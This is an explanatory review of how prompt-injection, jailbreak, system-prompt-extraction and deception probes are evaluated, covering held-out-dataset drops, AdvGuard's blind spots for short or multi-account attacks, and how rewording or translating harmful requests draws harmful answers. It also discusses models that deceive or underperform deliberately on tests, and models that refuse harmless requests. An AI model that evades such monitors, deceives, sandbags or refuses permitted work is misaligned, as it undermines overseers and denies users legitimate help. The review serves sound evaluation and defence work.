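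Smaller leaks are harder to detect. If only 10% of the test items have a sibling in training, the copying classifier scores 55%. A test set of 1,000 items in clusters of four has only 250 independent labels, so one shuffle has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points and could easily hide a 5-point effect. Averaging 20 shuffles reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points. Smaller datasets need more shuffles. When Luo and colleagues ran a label permutation test on 100 prompts, the AUC averaged 0.497 but had a standard deviation of 0.072.

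A score above 50% shows that the detector can exploit siblings, but not how much it relied on them with the real labels. Memorising siblings is the only way to succeed on random labels, but with real labels the detector may learn something general about harm and rely less on siblings. Looser clusters may link prompts that merely share a topic, so an evaluator who uses them should read some of the linked pairs before calling the result a leak. The check also can't detect a cut-off chosen after the fact or the repeated use of held-out groups, since both happen outside the procedure it reruns. To find these, the evaluator needs the log of what the developer tried.

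### Plotting the score against distance

A simpler check is to find the most similar training item for each test item, group the test items into bands by that similarity, and compute the score in each band. The similarity measure should differ from the one used for clustering. If the score is about the same in every band, similar training items probably contribute little to it.

A detector may score higher on test items near the training data because it is copying, or because the items farther away are harder. To separate these causes, the evaluator can remove the training items most similar to the test items, retrain, and score the same test items again. The figures below are invented.

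| Similarity to nearest training item | Share of test items | Recall | Recall after removing near neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 10% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30% | 87% | 86% |
| Below 0.7 | 40% | 84% | 84% |

Overall recall falls from 88.2% to 85.6%, and most of the loss is in the top two bands. In the top band, recall drops by 13 points on the same test items, so item difficulty can't explain the drop. The remaining slope is small, with recall between 84% and 88% in every band. To check that the smaller training set didn't cause the drop, the evaluator should also retrain after removing the same number of items at random.

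The plot is useful only if its distance measure is good. When the parent requests are recorded, the evaluator should measure the distance between them rather than between the disguised prompts.

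## How detector scores change when whole datasets or attack families are held out

Detectors of malicious prompts usually score lower when the evaluator holds out whole datasets, but the size of the drop varies widely. In Fomin's study of 18 pooled datasets, the detector's accuracy barely fell on some held-out datasets and fell by 25 points on one.

### Prompts from new sources

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and compared random folds with leave-one-dataset-out.

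| Model | AUC, random folds | AUC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The reported drops in AUC range from 8.0 to 16.5 points, where a point is 0.01. (The rounded AUCs for the smallest model imply a drop of 16.9 points.) All four probes look equally good under random folds, even though two of them lose about twice as much as the others when datasets are left out. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached an AUC of 0.910 with datasets left out, no better than the 8B version.

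Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUC of 0.997 on these. A separate test set does little to show how well a probe will do on unseen datasets if it comes from the same sources as the training data. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when that whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
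|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The false-alarm rate on Enron rises from 0.8% to 17.4%, and the share of missed attacks on Mosscap rises from 0.5% to 20.6%. The deepset gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance, since the official test set has only 116 prompts. The two accuracy columns also use different prompts from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.

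Some of these losses could come from a badly placed threshold, because the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0.5 in every dataset. On BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, F1 was 17 points lower with this threshold than with the best one for that dataset. On Jayavibhav, the difference was less than 1 point, so its drop, the largest in the table, came from the probe being worse at telling attacks from benign prompts.

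Datasets with a single label might also exaggerate the drop, so Fomin repeated the comparison on five datasets that contain both labels and found an accuracy gap of 12.5 points. This supports the main finding, but the calculation seems to have used a different setup. Adding a sixth dataset, BIPIA, raised the gap to 41.1 points, but the main probe's accuracy on those six datasets is about 74%, so its gap could be at most 26 points.

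Results for one held-out dataset do not carry over well to another, even when the attacks are of the same type. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of the attacks in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both datasets consist mostly of plain harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the attacker's instructions arrive in a software tool's output, but labeled 63.1% of BIPIA prompts correctly. Results also depend on the model, as the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

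### Holding out an attack type

Fomin also left out whole categories of datasets. The figures are accuracies for the Llama-3.1-8B probe.

| Category | One dataset left out at a time | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Plain harmful requests show by far the largest fall. The category contains only AdvBench and HarmBench, which together make up less than 1% of the collection, so a smaller training set or a different label balance can't explain the drop. The two datasets have similar activations in the model, and Fomin concludes that training on one helped the probe with the other. If an evaluator had held out only AdvBench, its 90.8% score would have looked like good evidence about new harmful requests, though much of it probably depended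 on training with HarmBench.

The small change for jailbreaks is weak evidence of transfer, because the probe still saw jailbreaks in training when the whole category was held out. Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain jailbreaks, but they were grouped separately as mixed datasets and stayed in the training data. Indirect injections are a better test, and the other datasets in that category seem to have helped little even when the probe trained on them. Recall on LLMail, a set of attacks delivered by email, rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were removed from the training data. The 62.3% for indirect injections should be about 68% according to the separate results for each dataset, so differences of a point or two mean little here.

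Ready-made detectors perform just as unevenly across attack types. Fomin compared Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, with the probe at a 3% false-alarm rate, using only predictions on datasets held out of the probe's training.

| Attack type | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 60.4% |
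| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% |

Meta designed Llama Guard to moderate conversations, so its high recall on harmful requests and low recall on injections make sense. A single average over all attacks would depend mostly on how many of each kind the benchmark included. The same study tested deepset's prompt-injection detector, which caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Its developers had presumably chosen a threshold that worked on their own data.

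### How much of the drop is lost ranking

Fomin's AUC of 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes. Based on the published dataset sizes, only about 2% of the malicious-benign prompt pairs used to compute it come from a single dataset. The rest compare scores from two different probes, whose scales may differ. A neural network with one hidden layer had nearly the same average accuracy as the linear probe (79.7% against 80.6%) but a pooled AUC of only 0.841, which mismatched scales could explain.

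In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts in total. For the seven datasets with both labels, they computed one AUC from the pooled scores and another by averaging the AUCs of the separate datasets.

| Probe | What it reads | Pooled AUC | Mean AUC per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The last token of the user's message | 0.796 | 0.814 |
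| Mean linear | The average of the last 16 tokens | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| MLP (a small neural network) | All tokens, weighted equally | 0.747 | 0.844 |
| Attention | All tokens, with learned weights | 0.810 | 0.918 |
| MultiMax | The tokens with the strongest signals | 0.839 | 0.879 |

The choice of measure changes which probe looks best. The attention probe comes third on pooled AUC and first on the mean, while the MLP comes last on pooled AUC but beats the linear probe on the mean.

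David and colleagues compare these results with an AUC of 0.998 under random folds. On held-out datasets, the attention probe loses 18.8 points by pooled AUC but 8.0 by mean AUC, so more than half of its drop may come from pooling. The MLP loses 25.1 points by pooled AUC and 15.4 by mean AUC. The linear probe, the kind used in the earlier study, loses 20.2 and 18.4. Most of the linear probe's drop therefore seems to come from ranking examples less accurately within each dataset, and the same is probably true of the earlier study's fall from 0.996 to 0.912.

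This comparison is still flawed because the 0.998 is computed from pairs of prompts across all 29 sources, and many of those pairs, such as an email and a jailbreak, are easy to separate. Ranking prompts within one dataset is harder, even when the probe has trained on that dataset. Measuring the loss exactly would also require the AUC within each dataset under random folds, which neither study reports.

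Recall at a strict false-alarm rate falls further. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign prompts raise an alarm, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks under random folds. It caught an average of 38.9% on held-out datasets containing both attacks and benign prompts, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset to keep false alarms at 1%. Because of this reset, differences in scale between probes cannot affect the figure. The comparison has the same flaw as before, since the benign prompts in these datasets are harder to tell from the attacks than Enron emails are.

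With a single threshold of 0.5 for all sources, the five probes were 77.5% to 82.1% accurate on held-out datasets, compared with over 99% under random folds. All five wrongly flagged more than 97% of APIGen-MT, a benign set of conversations in which a model uses software tools. One possible reason is that many of the tool-use conversations in their training data contained attacks.

*Latent Undertow* is more an extension of the earlier study than an independent check, since Fomin is a co-author and the 29 datasets include all 18 of the original ones. But the overlap makes it possible to test whether a linear probe does better on a held-out dataset after training on more sources.

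| Held-out dataset | Linear probe, 18-dataset collection | Linear probe, 29-dataset collection |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 40.4% |
| deepset | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Qualifire | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeGuard | 96.7% | 97.5% |

Accuracy rose on three datasets and fell on three. The two studies trained their probes somewhat differently, and eight of the eleven added datasets are entirely benign, so this is weak evidence about how more attack data would affect accuracy. But it doesn't support the idea that adding public datasets steadily improves results on unseen ones.

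### Typing errors compared with new datasets

*Latent Undertow* mainly studies typing errors, and it tests the same probe on both reworded prompts and unseen attack families. David and colleagues made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop. A language model judged that these edits nearly always preserved the request's meaning. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

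The edits have a large effect because the probe reads only the last token of the message, and a typo changes the activations mainly at the affected token and the few after it. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that text. This probe caught 99.3% of attacks in clean prompts and 98.7% in edited ones.

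The same change helped much less on held-out datasets, raising recall on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%. A developer could truthfully report that the improved probe withstands typing errors, but at that false-alarm rate it would still miss about half of the attacks from an unfamiliar source.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Fomin suggests that the gap arises because probes learn to recognise datasets. To check whether they could, he trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations that the main probe reads, and 96.6% using features from a *sparse autoencoder*. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right about 6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each stands for one recognisable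 concept.

A classifier could score high under random folds just by identifying which dataset each prompt came from. Suppose it gave each prompt a score equal to the malicious share of its dataset. HarmBench prompts would get 1, Enron emails 0, and Jayavibhav prompts about 0.5. With the published dataset sizes, its AUC would be 0.974 and its accuracy about 90%, although it could not distinguish an attack from a benign prompt in the same dataset.

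The AUC of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that the probe recognises attacks in general. The probe learned more than the source of each prompt, because it classified 94.5% of the official Jayavibhav test set correctly, where knowing the source alone would give about 50%. But it may have learned features specific to Jayavibhav, such as the phrasing of attacks in that dataset or the rule its creators used to label borderline prompts.

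It is harder to show that recognising the source causes the drop. Fomin took the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the largest weights in the Llama-3.1-8B probe and retrained the probe without each dataset in turn. He called a feature a *shortcut* if it lost at least half its weight when any one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features, 14 were shortcuts. The count falls to 7 if a shortcut must lose at least 70% of its weight, and rises to 28 if losing 30% is enough.

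Some of these features may detect real attacks. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts. A feature that recognised attempts to extract a password could lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because the only other dataset devoted to such attempts, Gandalf, has 114 prompts. The definition does not distinguish such a feature from one that recognises Mosscap's formatting.

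Removing the 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on held-out datasets with both labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had been the main cause of the drop, removing them should have raised the score. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and replace them, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Such redundancy is plausible among about 131,000 features, but it also means that the experiment cannot show whether the shortcuts cause the gap.

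Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem also failed to close the gap.

| Remedy | Change in the held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector if its internal features reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
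| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set shortcut features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Deleting the directions that identify datasets raised recall on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered recall on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, for a small loss overall. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin infers that information about the source partly overlaps with information about harm, so removing one damages the other.

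Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, so any direction that separates malicious prompts from benign ones also helps to tell those datasets apart. Even a probe that responded only to harm would therefore use some directions that identify datasets. A fairer test would need datasets that each contain both labels in similar proportions.

The remedies may also have failed because part of the gap comes from attacks missing from the probe's training data. They can reduce a probe's reliance on the source of a prompt, but they cannot train it to detect an attack that appears only in the held-out dataset. Either problem would lower the score on that dataset. Developers need the same attacks written by different people to fix a reliance on style, and new kinds of attack to cover the missing ones.

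### Near-duplicates or style

Holding out a dataset also removes all the near-duplicates within it from training, so part of the drop could have nothing to do with style. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of these prompts were benign, such as common instructions and email headers.

Fomin describes these copies as a leak that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes. But when one dataset is held out, the copies in the other datasets stay in the training data, so the leak remains and probably inflates the probe's score on held-out benign prompts. Fomin also writes that removing duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between random folds and held-out datasets, which is likely for copies shared between datasets.

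Copies within a dataset can raise the score under random folds but not when the whole dataset is held out, so removing them would narrow the gap between the two scores. The audit doesn't report how many there are, but they are probably common. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench is highly repetitive, and Mosscap contributes about 10,000 attempts to extract the same password, many of which must be close variants. BIPIA's prompts come from a program that inserts attack instructions into emails, code and tables, so the same instruction may appear in many prompts.

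Neither Fomin nor David and colleagues separate the effect of near-duplicates from that of style. That would require a run that keeps paraphrases in the same fold but leaves each dataset on both sides of the split. The Gate AI harness includes such a run, along with random folds and leave-one-dataset-out, but its published results omit the difference between random and grouped folds. Luo and colleagues come closer, because their AUC was lower when they held out families of wrappers than when they kept each request in one fold, and near-duplicate requests cannot explain that drop. But their detector predicted whether a model would answer harmfully, which is a different task.

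### A detector whose scores did not fall

AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, caught nearly every attack from families left out of its training (99.90% for one family and 100% for the other three). It did much better than the probes, which may be because of how it works.

The test of AdvGuard on unseen families concerns the stage that examines how the queries in a session relate to each other, which comes after a first stage that processes each query separately. The system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. When a group of linked queries has at least 30 members and an unusually high total similarity, the system passes it to a neural network that classifies graphs. The network receives only the strengths and arrangement of the links, not the words, so it cannot learn the phrasing of a particular dataset.

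The four attack families are also similar in that they all produce long series of related queries. One paraphrases its queries repeatedly, one optimises them with the help of other models, one uses a trained attacking agent, and one mutates existing prompts. The result is therefore good evidence that the network recognises this pattern in the output of an unfamiliar attack program, but little evidence that it would detect attackers who succeed in a few queries or spread them over several accounts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* acknowledges that very short sessions may escape early detection, and its threat model excludes attackers who cooperate across accounts.

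The researchers chose settings such as the 30-query minimum by testing them on attack data, and they do not report choosing them again with the held-out family excluded. The held-out families were therefore not completely new to the system, though this probably made little difference because recall was so close to 100%.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence, because the researchers split the benign prompts at random. Even for traffic similar to the training data, zero errors on about 1,000 benign graphs would normally be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. In the study's main tests against extraction attacks, the full AdvGuard system wrongly flagged up to about 3.4% of benign queries, with the highest rates on school mathematics problems and real ChatGPT conversations. These rates cover all of the system's stages, so they are not directly comparable with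 the zero, but they show that false alarms depend on the kind of traffic. AdvGuard also blocks the rest of a session once the network flags a group of queries, so a false alarm blocks a legitimate user's later queries too.

If the researchers left out one kind of benign traffic at a time, the hardest kind would probably be work with many similar queries, such as repeatedly editing a text.

On attacks with other aims, AdvGuard caught 93.65% of jailbreak queries with a false-alarm rate of 10.11%, and 94.31% of prompt injections with a false-alarm rate of 4.42%. Both results are worse than those for unseen families of extraction attacks, as expected from a larger change. They should be read with some caution, though, because the study reports exactly the same recall for a competing product, LLM Guard, in both tests.

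### Probes for deception

Probes can also monitor a model's own answers for deception, and new datasets often involve a different kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They paired simple factual statements with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probes learned to distinguish the two prompts using the model's activations.

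Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets from sources not used in training. These contain the model's answers in richer situations, such as concealing information or deliberately doing badly on a test. The standard probe had a mean AUC of 0.689. When they instead trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

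This gap of about 30 points has several causes. The standard probe was trained on only about 200 artificial statements, while each of the other probes was trained on the kind of deception it was tested on. The near-perfect scores may also depend partly on cues specific to each dataset. Still, the activations clearly contain information that separates deceptive from honest answers within a dataset, and the standard probe makes poor use of it. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than chance and means it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

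Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, model layers and tokens. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. So training on more facts of the same kind would probably help little with unseen types of deception, but changing the instructions that define honesty and deception could help a lot.

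They wrote 23 pairs of system prompts for specific kinds of behaviour, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and 34 pairs that varied the general wording. The table gives the mean AUC over the ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

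The best specialised probe beat the standard one on every dataset. On the difficult part of MASK, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. But 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, and Natarajan and colleagues call it a ceiling, because they picked the best probe for each dataset using the same scores they report. The best of 23 probes would usually beat a standard probe somewhat even if matching the prompts to the type of deception made no difference. The researchers also report that specialised probes chosen in advance often beat the standard probe on synthetic examples of a known type, which is better evidence that matching helps, though only for synthetic examples.

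The 0.721 average is closer to what a developer could expect from a single probe on new datasets. The researchers chose that probe using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets, and excluded those examples from the final test. But the test still included other examples from those three datasets. An average over only the seven datasets that did not influence the choice would be a cleaner estimate.

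## Measuring how a model's behaviour varies across rewordings of one request

An evaluator who can't retrain a language model can still test whether its behaviour depends on wording. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several versions of each request, all with the same intent.
2. Check that each version has kept the intent, and drop the ones that haven't.
3. Send every version to the model under the same settings and score every answer.
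4. Summarise the scores for each request before combining them.

This tests only the rewording claim, however many versions the evaluator writes.

### Checking that the intent survives

If a rewording changes the request, the model may be right to treat it differently. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, uses a rule that people can check by hand. At the strictest of its three levels, a new version must keep exactly the same entities, events and actions as the original and change only the words. "How do I open a lock?" fails this test as a version of "How do I pick a lock?" because it omits picking, so an answer about using the key would satisfy it.

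Most evaluators use embeddings or a language model as judge to check whether a rewording keeps the original intent, and both methods make mistakes. If answers to harmful requests are graded against the original request, a rewording that has lost its harmful intent will mostly get harmless answers, which makes the model look safer than it is. If a harmless request becomes harmful when reworded, the evaluator counts a justified refusal as an error. It makes sense for a person to read the rewordings whose outcome differs from the original's, since a changed intent distorts the results most in those cases.

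### Four summaries

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on five harmful requests, each worded in four ways. In this made-up table, 1 means a harmful answer and 0 means a safe one.

| Request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Car theft | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| Cheque forgery | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Phone tapping | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Smuggling | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

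The *mean rate* is the share of all answers that are harmful, which is 5 out of 20 for both models. The *share of requests whose outcome changes* is the proportion of requests that get at least one harmful and one safe answer. The *worst case per request* counts a request as a failure if any of its versions gets a harmful answer.

The fourth summary divides the variance of the scores into a part within requests and a part between them. If a share *p* of a request's versions get harmful answers, the variance among all the request's versions is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance within requests is the average of this over all requests. The variance between requests is the variance of the five values of *p*. For Model A, the variance is 0.0375 within requests and 0.15 between them, and for Model B it is 0.1625 and 0.025. The total variance is 0.1875 for both models.

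| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 25% | 25% |
| Requests whose outcome changes | 20% | 80% |
| Worst case per request | 40% | 80% |
| Share of variance within requests | 20% | 87% |
| Share of variance between requests | 80% | 13% |

With only four versions per request, chance alone makes the request averages differ, so the share between requests is too high. The standard correction subtracts the part due to chance, which lowers the share to 78% for Model A and to zero for Model B. Statisticians call this corrected share the *intra-cluster correlation*.

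The mean rate is the right forecast for users who ask once, in wordings like the tested ones. The worst case is more relevant for an attacker who keeps rewording a refused request, and by that measure Model B is twice as bad as Model A. Model A's developer has to fix its handling of lock-picking and perhaps car theft, while Model B's developer has a more general problem, because almost any request can get a harmful answer in some wording. The share of requests whose outcome changes with wording should always be reported with the mean, since a model that gives a harmful answer to everything would score zero.

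### The worst case depends on the number of versions

Adding a version can turn a safe request into a failure but never the reverse, so the worst case can only rise or stay the same. The next table gives the worst case for the two models when the evaluator uses only some of the four versions, averaged over all possible choices of versions.

| Versions per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
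| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 47% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% |

If each version of a request independently has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of *m* versions gets one is 1 − 0.95^*m*, or 23% for five versions and 64% for twenty. An evaluator could make almost any model look unsafe by writing enough versions, or safe by writing only two. Evaluators therefore have to fix the number of versions before the test and report it with the result. If the intent check removes versions of some requests, the evaluator can average over equal-sized subsets, as in the table.

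*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how rewording queries affected the scores of an older model, Llama-2-70B-chat. Higher scores are better. With one wording per query, the average score was 29.2. Taking the worst score for each query, the average was 14.0 with five wordings and 9.4 with eleven. The average was still falling at eleven wordings, though more slowly.

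### Repeating identical prompts as a control

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Most models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but tiny numerical differences in the hardware can still change the answer. An evaluator who runs each version of a request only once can mistake this variation, or a judge's errors, for sensitivity to wording.

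Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, repeating each prompt unchanged with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the labels differed across seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts at temperature 0 and 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge. When all five answers to a prompt at temperature 0 were identical, the judge still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 prompts with one model and 9 of 154 with another.

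The control is to send the original prompt as many times as there are wordings, with the same settings and the same judge. If the outcome changes for 30% of requests across five wordings and for 12% across five repeats, roughly 18 percentage points are probably due to wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also repeats every wording, which splits the variance between items, wordings and repetitions. The variance between repetitions can't be separated from the rest with a single run, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three.

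Judge error inflates the worst-case failure rate, which counts a request as failed if any version fails, much more than the mean failure rate. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, at random. The mean rises by at most 1 percentage point, but with five versions per request, 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5) of the requests whose answers are all safe are counted as failures. Repeating identical prompts reveals random errors like these but not consistent errors on one kind of version, such as translations, so the evaluator also needs human labels for a sample of each kind.

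Rigid scoring rules can also make a model seem more sensitive to rewording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the same questions into 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, but only half a point when a language model judged its written answers. Individual outcomes can still change when the average barely moves. Even when people marked the answers, only 73% of the sampled questions had the same outcome under all 12 templates.

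### Harmful requests in five forms

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the whole procedure to harmful requests. They prepared four other versions of each of 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench: a paraphrase made by translating into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models received the same texts at temperature 0. A judge from a different company, a version of Claude, decided whether each answer gave useful help with the original request.

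The mean in the table below is taken over the five published rates for each model. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless prompts, from a separate test, that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Harmful, original wording | Harmful, mean of five forms | Harmful in at least one form | Harmless, newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
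| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

The two Gemini models scored almost the same on the original wording but behaved differently across rewordings. Over all five forms, Pro had the lower mean, but its worst case was 7 points higher than the other model's. Pro refused some forms and not others for 38.6% of requests, compared with 29.2% for the other Gemini model and 15% to 18% for the two GPT models.

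No single form drew the most harmful answers from every model. Of 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, only six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers. The tests could have missed moderate effects, because few requests changed outcome in any one comparison. Other rewordings can change average rates more. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found some that changed one model's rate by a large factor. Two language models and two people checked the intent of those rewordings.

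Harmful answers clustered by request. If they had occurred independently across the five forms at the measured rates, 26% to 58% of requests, depending on the model, would have drawn a harmful answer in at least one form. Only 12% to 28% did. A substantial part of the variance is therefore between requests, so these models are less extreme than Model B.

Testing with one randomly chosen form finds, on average, 53% of the requests that fail in at least one of the five forms. Testing with two forms finds 73%, with three 85% and with four 93%. Testing with all five finds 100% by definition, so these percentages would fall if a sixth form exposed new failures. Zhou and colleagues suggest planning for about three forms, but caution that these figures describe only their own set.

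As a control, they repeated each original prompt five times. None of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. This is strong evidence that random variation explains little of the result for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two models they checked. They did not run the control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. Larsen's results show that we can't assume noise is low for one model and judge because it is low for another, though his three-way labels also leave more room for change than a harmful/safe split.

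The judge agreed well with a human annotator across 185 answers. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86 for harmful answers overall. It was 0.92 for the English answers and just over 0.8 for the Chinese and mixed ones. The judge may therefore have made somewhat more errors on the new forms than on the originals, and these could explain a few of the new failures.

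A smaller worry is that rewording may have changed a request's intent. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the first three kinds of rewording kept the intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Counting only the versions judged to have kept it lowered the worst case for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9% and left GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 unchanged. The same judge rated both intent and harm, so a second judge or a person would make this check more convincing. Lost intent may also partly explain why DeepSeek-V3's rate of harmful answers fell to 6.8% on the indirect questions.

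As Zhou and colleagues admit, three of the four forms came from the same machine-translation tools and may share their quirks. This probably makes the forms more alike and the worst case lower than if different people had written them. The indirect questions came from a language model, and on their own they added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new failures in the three models with reported figures, so the translation software doesn't explain the whole effect. Versions written by people would still be a better guide to what users type.

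### Harmless requests that models refuse

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied the opposite error, in which models refuse harmless requests. They took 2,000 harmless requests from three public datasets and had five variants written for each. A variant had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original, share no more than 90% of its characters by Jaccard similarity, and get a middling risk score from three classifiers. About 10,700 prompts remained after these checks.

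The 0.60 limit is loose. Gallivanone and colleagues used the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and found that even a limit of 0.80 often grouped requests with different meanings. Because the prompts have middling risk scores, some may also be harmful enough to justify a refusal. Some of the apparent contradictions could therefore be sensible responses to different requests.

Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but had "confusion rates" of 40.88% and 0.40%. To compute this rate, they identified the five most similar accepted prompts for each refused one. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, using the model's token embeddings, word probabilities and *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The confusion rate is the share of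 refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.

Much of this hundredfold difference comes from the cut-off. The average score was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.034. The cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but far into the upper tail of Qwen's scores, so a modest difference in averages produces a very large difference in rates. The perplexity component, which has half the weight, is also rescaled by its smallest and largest values, so a few extreme prompts could shift a model's scores.

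A more basic problem is that the confusion rate does not measure whether a model treats versions of the same request differently. The accepted neighbours can come from anywhere in the dataset, so a request that the model refuses in all its versions still gets five neighbours and a score. The share of requests whose outcome changes between wordings would be easier to interpret, but it can't be calculated from the refusal rate. Mistral's 499 refusals could come from about 83 requests refused in all six wordings, with almost no contradictions, or from 499 requests, a quarter of the total, each refused in only one wording.

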